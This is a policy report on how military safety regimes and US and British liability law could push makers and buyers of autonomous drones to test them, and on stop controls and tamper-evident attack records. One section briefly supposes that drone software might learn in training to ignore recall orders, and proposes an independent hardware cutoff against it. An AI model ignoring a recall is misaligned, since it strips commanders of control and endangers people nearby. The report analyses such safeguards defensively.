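On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire near Kandahar in Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely escaped during refuelling and reached a very hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the aircraft's design for decades.

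The Ministry of Defence had recently paid for a safety case for the Nimrod, a written argument, with evidence, that the aircraft was safe enough for a particular use. It should have exposed the danger. BAE Systems, the contractor that supported the Nimrod, prepared it between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who investigated for the government, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open without making this clear to the ministry, and had misjudged the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the company the ministry had hired as an independent adviser, had not done its job properly either.

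Everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they were filling in a form to confirm what they already believed. An arms company that responds to questions about a crash by citing total flight hours encourages its customers to reason the same way.

Haddon-Cave also blamed cost-cutting. After a defence review in 1998, the ministry had ordered its logistics organisation to cut costs by 20 per cent, and senior people had become preoccupied with savings and reorganisation. Officials had to account for the budget target every year but hardly ever for the safety case, so the crew's safety suffered without anyone deciding to sacrifice it. The ministry's own airmen flew in the aircraft, and even that danger to its own side was not enough to make it careful.

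The government responded in 2010 by creating the Military Aviation Authority. The regulator is part of the Ministry of Defence but separate from the organisations that buy and fly aircraft. It writes the safety rules, audits compliance and can withhold or withdraw approvals. Named senior officers, called duty holders, are now personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft under their command, and must stop flights if they cannot justify that risk. This responsibility gives them a legal reason to ask what is in the safety case.

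### The submarine that changed the Navy's rules

The American submarine *Thresher* sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep-diving trial, with 129 people on board. The Navy's investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, which shorted electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The crew then tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks, but ice seems to have blocked the air lines.

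*Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that faced full sea pressure. During the boat's last period in the shipyard, workers checked 145 of them with ultrasound and found about 14 per cent below standard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were substandard. The yard did not check the rest before the boat went to sea.

The Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme that same year. It covers only what a submarine needs to keep water out and to get back to the surface if water comes in. Builders have to keep proof of what each critical part is made of, who worked on it and how it performed in inspection, and a submarine without that proof does not get its certificate. Any exception needs the agreement of separate engineering and safety officials as well as the programme manager, who answers for cost and schedule.

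In the 48 years up to and including the loss of *Thresher*, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. In the more than 60 years since, it has lost one, *Scorpion*, which sank with 99 men in 1968 and did not have full SUBSAFE certification.

The comparison somewhat overstates the programme's effect. At the old rate the Navy would have lost about 21 more submarines by now, but many of the early losses involved primitive boats. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963 the Navy lost three submarines, including *Thresher*, or one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten since. Of the other two, one was destroyed by fire and one by a collision, and SUBSAFE is not mainly about either. Better training and a smaller fleet must also have helped. Even so, one loss instead of an expected ten is a large improvement. In 2005 the certified submarine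 *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed and made it home, with one sailor dead.

SUBSAFE has also accepted paperwork that was complete but partly false. For about 30 years, until 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state falsified strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. No submarine sank as a result, partly because designers had allowed a margin for weak steel. But a component supplier's test records provide little assurance unless somebody occasionally repeats the tests.

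### Whether such checks would suit cheap drones

In both cases the people in charge of safety can hold up an aircraft or a submarine, and they are not responsible for delivering it on time. The American operational test office isn't responsible for delivery dates either, but it cannot hold up a weapon. The officials who sign under Directive 3000.09 can refuse approval, but they work for a secretary who measures the department by its speed. SUBSAFE's officials also benefited from having a short list of things to protect, which kept managers from trading them away one by one, and from the Navy's practice of teaching the story of *Thresher* to people born long after it sank.

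Each set of checks also followed a single accident that killed everyone on board a crewed machine. Drones may never cause such an accident. If they kill one or two soldiers at a time, in different units and during a war, there may be no public inquiry that leads to a regulator.

The cost of certification is a more practical obstacle. A submarine costs billions of dollars and serves for 30 years or more, so the Navy can afford to keep records on every valve. If certifying a drone's design cost $20 million, it would add $400 per drone across 50,000 drones, or 2 per cent of the price of a $20,000 drone. For a batch of 500, it would add $40,000 per drone, twice the drone's price. An army can therefore afford to certify a design that it buys in bulk, but not one that it buys in small lots and replaces every few months.

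The British army's Watchkeeper, an unarmed surveillance drone, was supposed to enter service around 2010 but was not cleared until 2014, partly because it had to satisfy the new regulator. At least five had crashed by 2018, and the government decided in 2024 to retire it. The crashes killed nobody, so the regulator may have protected people on the ground even though it did not save the aircraft. But an army at war could not wait four years for a drone. The regulator has since divided drones into categories by the danger they pose, with much lighter rules for small ones. Those categories were designed mainly around the risk of a drone falling on someone, which is a poor measure of the risk from one that carries a warhead and chooses its own target.

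SUBSAFE's narrow boundary is the idea that transfers best to autonomous weapons. An army could certify only the parts that arm the warhead, receive the recall signal and keep the drone inside its permitted area. Engineers could then keep updating the vision software without a new certificate, much as the X-62A's safety monitor lets engineers change the aircraft's AI. This would work only if updates to the vision software could not alter the certified software.

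The boundary would leave out the software that distinguishes friend from enemy, where the worst known accidents began. No certificate for that software could stay valid for long. A checker could instead keep its own collection of pictures and simulated engagements, hidden from the supplier, and run every new version against it overnight. If the new version attacked more friendly vehicles than the old one, the checker would delay the update. This would take a few hours rather than a few months, but it would catch faults only in conditions that the collection covered.

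Someone outside the programme would have to control that collection, keep adding data from the front, and have the authority to block an update even when a commander is waiting for it. In the United States, the operational test office is the obvious candidate, but it would need software engineers, its own test data, and the authority to block updates, which Congress has never given it.

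## Who answers for an accident

Suppose the drone passes every check, goes to the front and kills two soldiers from the squad that launched it. It had snowed overnight, the squad's carrier was under netting, and the vision model labelled the carrier as the enemy vehicle the drone was looking for. The soldiers' families want compensation and an explanation. They could try to sue the government, the integrator or the company that made the vision model.

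A company or ministry that expects to pay for deaths has a reason to spend money preventing them. A lawsuit can also force it to hand over test records that outsiders would not otherwise see. American law blocks many of these suits, mostly under rules that judges developed before autonomous weapons became a concern.

### Suing the government

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. Congress gave general consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue over the negligence of federal employees much as they could sue a private employer. The act has no general exception for soldiers, but the US Supreme Court created one in *Feres v. United States* (1950).

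The ruling covered three cases. One soldier had died in a barracks fire that his family blamed on a defective heating plant. Another had died after treatment by Army surgeons. The third had survived an Army operation, but a later surgeon found a towel 30 inches long in his stomach, marked "Medical Department U. S. Army". The court held that the government is not liable for injuries that arise from "activity incident to service". One of its reasons was that Congress already compensated soldiers without making them sue. The widow in the second case stood to receive more than $22,000 in government benefits, while Illinois law would have allowed her at most $15,000 in damages.

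The rule applies even far from the battlefield. In 2021 an Air Force sergeant, Cameron Beck, was riding home for lunch, off duty, when a civilian government employee distracted by her phone turned a van in front of him and killed him. The lower courts rejected his widow's suit, and in November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear it. Justice Sotomayor (2025), in *Beck v. United States*, called such results "deeply unfair" but left it to Congress to change them. Congress has made one narrow exception, for some medical malpractice. Figley (2019), who teaches law, defended the rule before a House subcommittee, saying that the justices of 1950 had tried in good faith to work out what Congress intended.

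If the rule covers a man on his way to lunch, it also covers a squad launching a drone. Overturning the rule might not help the families, because the act itself excludes claims arising from "combatant activities" in time of war and claims arising in a foreign country.

The families would still receive a $100,000 death gratuity for each soldier, a monthly benefit if they qualify and, in most cases, up to $500,000 of life insurance. They get this money quickly and without having to prove fault. But the amount is the same whether the drone went through 3,000 trials or none, and the purchasing office pays none of it. Letting soldiers sue would not fully solve that problem, since a Treasury fund pays most court judgments against the government. Lawsuits would affect the purchasing office mainly through publicity, when lawyers obtained its emails about the snow trials it had cancelled.

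### Suing the integrator

The integrator is a private company, so the families can sue it under ordinary state law. But it has a special defence under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988).

David Boyle was the co-pilot of a Marine helicopter that crashed into the sea off Virginia in 1983. He survived the impact but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded $725,000. The Supreme Court set out a rule under which the manufacturer might owe nothing. A supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

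The court reasoned that designing a weapon involves trading safety against effectiveness in combat, and that the government should make that choice. If juries could hold suppliers liable for following approved designs, it said, suppliers would refuse the work or raise their prices, and taxpayers would end up paying the damages.

The defence doesn't cover everything the government buys. If an official orders standard helicopters by model number, the government has not really chosen how the hatch opens. If a contract specifies how much an air conditioner must cool a room but not how to build it, the maker can obey both the contract and a state law that requires a safety feature.

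The drone could be on either side of this line. Its software attacks a vehicle when its confidence that the vehicle is hostile passes a threshold. A lower threshold lets fewer enemies escape but puts more friendly vehicles in danger. If Pentagon engineers studied that trade-off and approved the threshold, the integrator has a good defence. If the contract only required the drone to find 90 per cent of enemy vehicles and left the rest to the integrator, the drone is more like the air conditioner.

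*The Dual-Use AI Boom*, a legal commentary, argues that all three conditions are harder to meet for AI, because specifications tend to describe functions, conformity is a matter of probability and the supplier usually understands the failures better than its customer. Defining conformity by probability could also help suppliers. If the specification allows one mistaken attack in 1,000, a drone with that error rate conforms to it, even if one of its mistakes kills two soldiers.

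### A reason to report faults, or not to look for them

The court added the duty to warn because, without it, a supplier that reported a danger might lose the contract, while one that kept quiet would owe nothing. But the duty covers only dangers the supplier knows about. Justice William Brennan objected in his dissent that the defence would protect a supplier however obvious the defect, "so long as the contractor missed it".

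An example shows how both could be right. Suppose a trial in snow would cost the integrator $1 million, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the drone has a fault which the trial would reveal. Repairing it would cost the integrator $5 million. If the fault remains, there is a 50 per cent chance that it kills somebody and leads to a $40 million claim, in which the court would discover whatever the integrator had known.

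| What the integrator does | Average cost with the Boyle defence ($ million) | Average cost without it ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the trial | 0 | 2.0 |
| Runs the trial and reports and repairs any fault | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Runs the trial and hides any fault | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Once the integrator has found a fault, reporting it is much cheaper than hiding it, as the court intended. But the defence makes it cheapest not to run the trial at all, whereas without it the integrator would run the trial and report what it found.

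A real integrator has other reasons to look for faults, such as winning the next order or honouring a warranty, and it will learn about faults that appear every day whether it looks or not. The defence therefore does the most harm with rare faults that only a special trial would reveal, such as mistaking a friendly vehicle under netting in the snow.

A lower court had used a stricter rule, which protected a supplier only if it had played little part in the design, or if it had warned the government in time about the risks and any safer designs it reasonably knew of, and the government had clearly told it to go ahead. The Supreme Court rejected this rule because it did not want to discourage suppliers from contributing to designs by "placing the contractor at risk unless it identifies all design defects". That concern is fair, but Congress could address it by giving the defence only to suppliers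 that had completed tests agreed with the government beforehand. A supplier that skipped those tests would lose its protection, but one that completed them would not have to guarantee that it had found every defect.

### Accidents in combat

Until 2026, several courts gave suppliers broader protection if the accident happened in a war. They extended the exception for combatant activities, which Congress had written for the government, to companies.

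One early case arose after the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis air-defence system, and the Ninth Circuit (1992), a federal appeals court, ruled against them on both claims.

A year later a judge in California applied the same reasoning to American troops. During the Gulf War, a Maverick missile fired by a US aircraft had killed six Marines in an armoured vehicle, and their families blamed a manufacturing defect. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co*, Judge Letts (1993) dismissed the case. He wrote that in wartime the benefit of getting weapons to the front quickly far outweighs the risk of bad workmanship, and that fear of lawsuits would make manufacturers too cautious. The government could discipline a careless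 manufacturer by ending its contracts or prosecuting it.

This is the report's earlier argument about delay, but Letts applied it too broadly. He admitted that, as far as anyone knew, all the equipment used in the Gulf War was made in peacetime, when another inspection would not have kept soldiers waiting. And the government can discipline a manufacturer only if it learns of the defect and is willing to disrupt its own supply.

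On 22 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the broad version of this protection by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. In 2016, Winston Hencely, a soldier at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, confronted a man who then set off a suicide vest. The bomber worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, a logistics company, and had built the bomb there with tools he did not need for his job. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because the company had not supervised him as its contract required. A lower court nevertheless dismissed Hencely's suit because the events took place in a war zone under military command.

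Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a contractor may share the government's protection when it did what the government told it to, but not when the government neither ordered nor authorised its conduct. The decision also overturned similar rules in at least two other appeals courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor … Are Not Preempted* (2026). Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, warned that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, so a jury might have to judge commanders' wartime decisions. Congress could still restore the wider protection.

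The case was about a service contract, so courts have not yet decided how the ruling applies to weapons. It should help the families most if the drone malfunctioned. If its processor failed at a temperature within its specification, for example, nobody in the government authorised that failure. If the drone did what the Pentagon had approved, the Boyle defence still applies.

The ruling may also change what suppliers write down. Robert Wagman, a lawyer at Bracewell (2026), advised contractors that take a shortcut to make sure they can prove the government directed it. An integrator told to drop the snow trials to meet a deadline now has a strong reason to get that order in writing, and an official who has to sign it may reconsider. But if the official signs, the integrator may escape liability because it followed orders, which would leave the families with nobody to sue, since the government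 is immune.

### When the evidence is secret

Even a strong case can fail because the evidence is classified. The widow of Nathan White, the Navy pilot killed by a Patriot missile in 2003, sued Raytheon, the manufacturer. She said the system had often mistaken friendly aircraft for missiles and that Raytheon knew this. Raytheon replied that the Army had known about the Patriot's limits for years, accepted them and concluded that its own operators could have prevented the accident.

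In *White v. Raytheon Company*, the secretary of the Army claimed the state secrets privilege over the Patriot's classification software, its identification system and the rules for firing it. Judge Stearns (2008) accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information. But he saw no way for Raytheon to defend itself fairly without revealing secrets, so he dismissed the suit before it reached a jury. Families of sailors killed when an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987 had faced the same problem when they sued the makers of the ship's missile defences. Judge Winter of a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of one of those suits on state secrets grounds.

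The *Hencely* ruling did not change this privilege, which is probably the greatest obstacle for the families of the two soldiers. Their case would depend on how the drone tells friend from enemy, and an army has good reason to hide that from people who might copy a friendly vehicle's appearance. But the official who claims the privilege may also lead the service that bought the weapon and skipped the test. The privilege protects careful and careless suppliers alike, so it weakens the motive to test.

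### Suing the maker of the vision model

The company that made the vision model may have less protection than the integrator. If it sold the Pentagon's integrator the same software it sells to other customers, no official approved the design, and the sale resembles the Boyle court's example of a stock helicopter ordered by model number. Selling software as a commercial product spares a company from disclosing its costs, but it may also weaken the Boyle defence.

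The families would still have to show that the model was defective and that the integrator had not misused it. The model's maker may have written in its documentation that it never tested the model on vehicles in snow. It would probably blame the integrator for ignoring this, and the integrator would blame the Army for launching in snow. American courts have also not settled when software counts as a product, which matters because people injured by a defective product often don't need to prove negligence.

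A supplier that loses such a case can have to pay for the Army's mistakes as well as its own. In 1977 the Supreme Court ruled that a company sued by an injured serviceman could not recover part of the damages from the government, even if the government was also at fault. Suppliers therefore have a reason to ask for protection in the contract.

### Indemnities and fraud

A 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, lets the Pentagon promise to cover a contractor's losses beyond what its insurance pays, if they result from "unusually hazardous" risks. The promise normally excludes losses caused by senior managers' wilful misconduct or bad faith, but it can cover ordinary carelessness. Without it, some companies would refuse to make explosives or rocket fuel, because a single accident could bankrupt them.

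An indemnity weakens the supplier's motive to test by moving the cost of an accident back to the government. The Pentagon could limit this effect by making the supplier pay the first part of any loss. In the example above, the integrator would still choose to run and report the snow trial if it had to pay more than $30 million of the $40 million claim. The Pentagon could also make the indemnity conditional on completing certain tests, as an insurer may insist on a sprinkler system.

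Fraud law has the opposite effect. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid by the government owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. If an integrator reported 300 clean trials when it had run only 100, and the government lost $20 million on the drones, the integrator would owe $60 million before penalties. An engineer who exposed the fraud by suing on the government's behalf would usually receive 15 to 30 per cent of that, or $9 million to $18 million.

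The act also counts "deliberate ignorance" and "reckless disregard" of the truth as knowledge. A supplier that avoids testing so as not to learn of a fault may keep its Boyle defence, but it takes a serious risk if it then certifies that the drone is safe. Buyers should make suppliers certify specific facts, such as how many trials they ran in snow, because a court could find almost nothing false in a promise of "proven performance" alone.

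Fraud law has two large gaps. The money recovered goes to the Treasury and the whistleblower, so the soldiers' families get nothing. And the Supreme Court held in 2016 that if the government pays a bill despite knowing that the supplier has not met a requirement, the payment is strong evidence that the requirement did not matter to the government. An office that knowingly accepts untested drones to meet a deadline therefore weakens any later fraud case against the supplier.

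### The same accident in Britain

Britain had a similar ban on suits by its soldiers until 1987, when Parliament lifted it for later injuries. Soldiers and their families can now sue the Ministry of Defence for negligence, except over decisions made during fighting, which have combat immunity.

The leading case, *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), involved friendly fire. In March 2003 a British Challenger tank fired on another near Basra in Iraq, killing two of the second tank's crew. The claimants said the ministry should have provided better training, as well as equipment to help crews recognise friendly vehicles. Britain's Supreme Court let the claims go ahead by four votes to three. The majority thought combat immunity should be narrow and might not cover decisions about equipment and training made long before the battle. They also warned judges not to impose unrealistic duties on the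 armed forces. The dissenters feared that courts would second-guess how the country prepares for war.

The families of two British soldiers could therefore argue that an official in England was negligent to cancel the snow trials. They would have to sue fairly soon, because a 2021 law set a firm six-year limit on most claims from overseas operations. The ministry could still object that the evidence was secret, but a British judge can hear secret evidence in a closed session, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the families. The families never see that evidence, which many lawyers consider unfair, but their case can at least reach a verdict.

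British law gives a ministry more reason to test than American law does, because the ministry can be liable for choices made in peacetime, when delaying a weapon to test it leads to the fewest deaths. But this did not prevent the Nimrod disaster, which happened 19 years after Parliament lifted the ban on service members suing. Compensation is small compared with the price of an aircraft, and officials rarely expect that they will have to explain an accident themselves.

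### Commanders, officials and engineers

People may take more care if they could lose their careers or go to prison. In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot bombed Canadian soldiers training near Kandahar, killing four. The Air Force reprimanded him for dereliction of duty and fined him about $5,700. The drone in the valley has no pilot to punish. Its commander could be guilty of dereliction for launching it in conditions the manual forbade, but if the manual did not mention snow, it is hard to say what the commander did wrong.

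Programme officials are even less exposed to lawsuits. When a federal employee is negligent at work, the government generally replaces the employee as defendant, and the Feres rule then blocks the injured soldier's claim. An official who cancels a weapon test therefore risks little more than a bad report.

Engineers can go to prison for lying but seldom do for making mistakes. A metallurgist in Washington state who falsified strength tests on submarine castings was sentenced to two and a half years, and her employer paid about $10.9 million to settle the government's claims. If she had only tested too few castings, she probably would not have been charged. That distinction is sensible, because engineers who feared prison for every error would stop writing down their doubts.

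Nobody can assign blame until an investigation has found out what happened, and the findings can take a long time to become public. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a US strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began. As far as anyone has reported, the strike did not involve an autonomous weapon, but the US military was using Maven, Palantir's targeting software, to help choose targets. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. If the Pentagon has not publicly explained the deaths of so many children in that time, despite worldwide attention,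 the families of two soldiers might wait much longer for an explanation.

### Whether anyone deserves the blame

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that even without slow investigations or legal immunity, there might be nobody who deserved the blame for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon did. He imagined an aircraft, directed by AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered, and considered three candidates for blame.

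The programmers might be to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets, the buyer accepted that risk. The more a machine learns and decides for itself, the less its programmers can predict or control it, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

The commander who sent the aircraft could take responsibility, as commanders do for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow objected that a shell does not choose its target. If the machine really makes its own choices, the commander would be punished for a decision he or she did not make. That leaves the machine, which nobody can meaningfully punish because it cannot suffer. Since Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

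One reply is that commanders are responsible for the decision to launch. A person who releases a dangerous dog in a playground does not choose which child it bites, but is still to blame. This argument is convincing when the commander knew the danger, but less so for the squad's commander, who was told only that the drone had passed its tests.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller gave a different reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). Engineers build bridges to a standard of reliability that society has accepted. If a bridge collapses because an engineer fell short of that standard, the engineer is to blame. If a freak storm destroys a bridge that met the standard, perhaps nobody is to blame, and people do not conclude that building bridges is wrong. A weapon could have an agreed standard too, and those who set it would answer for setting it too low. This seems the strongest reply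 to Sparrow, but it depends on somebody stating the acceptable failure rate, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not state one.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior person could agree in advance to take the blame for whatever a weapon does. That person would then have a strong reason to ask about snow trials. The proposed duty to name an accountable commander is similar. However, the army might name someone too junior to delay the weapon and use that person as a scapegoat.

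Sparrow was writing about machines far more independent than the drone in the valley. The drone's mistake came from gaps in its training pictures and a cancelled trial, both the result of decisions people made. Responsibility is hard to assign in this case because it is spread among a dozen people, each of whom did something slightly unwise with incomplete information. To improve testing, an army needs to decide before an accident who will bear the cost, but it doesn't need to settle how much blame each person deserves.

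### Making the state pay without proof of fault

In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that a state should pay for serious violations of the laws of war by its autonomous weapons, even if nobody was at fault. International criminal law punishes people who commit war crimes deliberately or recklessly, but an autonomous weapon might kill civilians in serious violation of the laws of war without anyone having intended it or been reckless. Domestic law deals with unintended harm through torts, which are wrongs that lead to compensation instead of prison, and Crootof argued that international law needs an equivalent.

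The economic case for liability without fault is that a state that pays for all the harm its weapon does has a reason to run every test that costs less than the harm it prevents. No court has to judge how much testing was enough. The state also can't escape liability by not looking for faults, because it pays whether it knew about them or not. It could then recover some of the money from a supplier that was at fault.

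The hardest objection to Crootof's war torts proposal is that no international court could make a powerful state pay, and the states with the most autonomous weapons have the least reason to agree to such a system. Some critics worry that rich states would treat compensation as a fee for breaking the law, or that payment would replace the prosecution of people who acted recklessly. Crootof meant war torts to exist alongside war crimes, so the worry about prosecution applies more to how states might use the system than to the proposal itself. A state that must pay for every proven accident would also have a new reason to hide the evidence.

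War torts would not help the two soldiers' families, because accidentally killing one's own troops usually does not violate the laws of war. But a government could apply the same principle internally. American soldiers' families already receive compensation without proving fault. The Pentagon could charge the full cost of each death to the office that bought the weapon.

In the earlier example, charging the buying office for the harm to soldiers would lead it to pay for all three worthwhile rounds of testing instead of one. But an official who expects to leave after three of the drone's ten years in service would count only $39 million of the office's $130 million loss and pay for one round. The charge still helps, because without it the same official would pay for none.

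The Pentagon would also have to charge the office for delay, or the office would keep testing while soldiers died waiting for the drone. Congress could cancel out the charge for an accident by giving the office more money after each one. The Pentagon could charge the right office only if investigators could establish that the drone had killed the two soldiers and why.

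## Records, stop controls and inspection after fielding

When the drone exploded, it probably destroyed most of the evidence investigators need to work out why it killed the two soldiers. The squad's commander would have preferred to stop it before it reached them. To preserve evidence or stop a drone, the integrator has to build in the right equipment before the drone leaves the factory, and people in the field have to use that equipment properly.

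### Limits that need no radio

The simplest safeguards are limits that a commander sets before launch. A drone is allowed to attack only for a certain time, inside a certain area and against certain kinds of target. It disarms itself when it reaches a limit, and it can do this without contact with an operator.

A time limit leaves less time for the battlefield to change after launch. Suppose friendly patrols enter the valley at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance that a patrol arrives while the drone may attack is about 2.5 per cent if the limit is 15 minutes and about 18 per cent if it is two hours.

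An area limit depends on the drone's estimate of its own position, which an enemy can falsify. The time limit helps a little, because a drone that flies at 80 kilometres an hour for 15 minutes cannot get more than 20 kilometres from its launch point in still air, even if its position estimate is wrong, but it doesn't protect troops two kilometres away. Designers can add motion sensors, which false radio signals cannot affect, and have the drone disarm when the position estimated from those sensors disagrees with the one estimated from radio signals. A limit on targets depends on the vision model identifying them correctly, so it would not have saved a carrier that the model mistook for an enemy vehicle.

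These limits on area and time cost little to build, but they reduce the number of successful attacks, since an enemy tank that leaves the area after 14 minutes escapes. Commanders whose superiors count destroyed vehicles will tend to set wide areas and long times. Commanders also have to think about where friendly troops will be when they set the limits, and the integrator can blame them if the area was too large.

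### The stop command and the lost link

An operator who sees the drone heading for a friendly vehicle can send a stop command by radio. If an enemy is jamming the link, the drone receives nothing, which is also what it receives when the operator is content to let it continue. Its software therefore has no way to detect that a stop command was blocked. This makes the command least dependable in heavy fighting, when the operator may have the greatest need for it.

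Railway engineers solved a similar problem in the nineteenth century. Air pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, so if a hose breaks, the pressure falls and the train stops. A drone could work the same way if it attacked only while receiving a permission signal. Losing the link would then stop the attack, but an enemy could also stop it by jamming the signal, and armies want autonomous drones largely so that they can attack despite jamming.

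Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones under jamming and 400 lose the link before they attack. With a working link, operators would have stopped one attack in 200. Making the 400 drones break off would therefore prevent two mistaken attacks, but also 398 good ones. If each mistaken attack would kill three friendly soldiers, breaking off saves six lives. It is the better rule if each enemy vehicle that escapes goes on to kill 0.01 friendly soldiers on average, because that adds up to about four deaths. At 0.02 the total is about eight, and breaking off is the worse rule.

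The right rule therefore depends on where the drone is flying. Far behind enemy lines there are few friendly soldiers to hit, so the drone can reasonably carry on. In a valley that both armies are using, it should break off. The commander should be able to choose the rule before each launch, with breaking off as the default in case a tired soldier forgets. A drone that breaks off should disarm its warhead before it flies back, because otherwise it could endanger the people it returns to.

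Even with a working link, the operator may not have enough time to stop an attack. A drone that dives from 400 metres at 40 metres a second hits its target after ten seconds. If the video arrives one second late and the operator takes six seconds to notice the mistake and react, three seconds are left. An operator who is watching ten drones may not be looking at the right screen.

The army also has to keep false stop commands sent by the enemy from working, so the drone should accept only commands with the right code. If the squad loads the wrong code, the drone will reject its own operator's commands. This is a realistic mistake, since the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had not loaded its identification codes. A quick test before each launch would catch it. Such tests need no target or warhead, so an army could run thousands of them, though they would not show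 how the stop command works under jamming.

The stop command should go to a separate receiver that cuts power to the warhead's arming device, without passing through the software that plans the attack. If that software had learned in training to ignore recall orders, it could keep the drone flying but could not keep the warhead armed. Suppose the receiver adds $200 to the price of a drone, or $10 million for a fleet of 50,000. If one serious failure costs everyone a total of $200 million, as in the earlier example, the receivers pay for themselves if they lower the chance of a failure by five percentage points.

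A stop button can also shift blame unfairly. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how people blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over it. An integrator that fits a stop button can later argue that the soldier should have pressed it. To rebut this, the soldier needs a record of what was on the screen and for how long.

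### What to record

Several failures look the same from the ground, and a good record lets investigators tell them apart:

| What went wrong | Evidence in the record |
|---|---|
| The stop command never arrived | The ground station logged a command, but the drone's receiver did not |
| The software ignored the command | The receiver logged a valid command, and the attack continued |
| The drone used an old map | The date of the map of friendly positions |
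| An enemy sent false navigation signals | The satellite position moved away from the position given by the motion sensors |
| The vision model mislabelled a friendly vehicle | The image, the label and the model's confidence |

The record should also include the exact software version, so that engineers can rerun the decision on the same software.

A record is harder to save than to make because it has to leave the drone before the warhead explodes. Suppose a record with a few images takes up three megabytes. A good link carrying one megabit a second would send it in 24 seconds. If jamming cut the rate to ten kilobits a second, sending it would take 40 minutes, longer than the whole flight. The drone could still send a few hundred bytes of text in under a second, giving the label, the confidence and the last command received. It could also eject a small memory unit before it dives, but soldiers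 would have to be able to retrieve it. Army investigators will therefore often have a complete record of the operator's actions but only a summary of the drone's.

People may want to change a record after an accident. A cryptographic hash function makes such changes detectable. It turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, often called its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same fingerprint.

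Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta showed in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) how to link fingerprints in a chain. If H is the hash function and R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the records of three attacks, the fingerprints are

F₁ = H(R₁), F₂ = H(F₁, R₂), F₃ = H(F₂, R₃).

Anyone who alters the second record changes F₂, and therefore F₃ and every later fingerprint. But a person who holds the whole chain could alter a record and recalculate every later fingerprint. To prevent this, the holder has to give the latest fingerprint to somebody else. Surety, a company that used this method, published a fingerprint every week from 1995 in the classified advertisements of The New York Times. It would have had to alter thousands of printed newspapers to cover up a change.

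The army can therefore keep its secret records while the operational test office keeps the fingerprints, which reveal almost nothing. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints for 10,000 attacks a year would take up 320 kilobytes. If the integrator held the only copy of the records, it could improve its software quickly but could also hide a defect, while an army with the only copy could hide a cancelled trial or a commander's mistake. Either would run a much greater risk of being caught if an outsider held the fingerprints.

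However, a matching fingerprint proves only that the record hasn't been altered since the fingerprint was deposited. A faulty sensor can record false data, and a dishonest official can leave out an attack. Numbering the warheads helps reveal omissions, because every warhead that has left the store should either have a record or still be in somebody's possession.

Somebody also has to read the records. If analysts spent two hours on each of 500 attacks chosen at random from the year's 10,000, the work would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year for one person. They would almost certainly find an example of the drone selecting a friendly vehicle if it did so in one attack in 100, usually without hitting the vehicle, but they would have only a 40 per cent chance if it did so in one attack in 1,000. Software should therefore search all the records for warning signs, such as an attack that continued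 after a stop command, and pass those to the analysts.

### Why near misses go unreported

A near miss, such as a drone that dives at a friendly carrier and lands in a ditch, gives an army the same warning as a fatal accident, but nobody dies. Suppose a type of drone averages one fatal accident per 5,000 attacks and 20 near misses per fatal accident. Over 1,000 attacks, there is an 18 per cent chance of a fatal accident and a 98 per cent chance of at least one near miss. The chance that headquarters hears of a near miss is 86 per cent if soldiers report half of them, but only 33 per cent if they report one in ten.

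Soldiers have good reasons not to report near misses. Whoever reports one has to fill in forms and may get the blame, and the unit may lose a weapon it needs. Most of the benefit of reporting goes to other units, so this is another externality. In the Second World War, submarine crews hid changes they had made to faulty torpedoes, which delayed the repairs.

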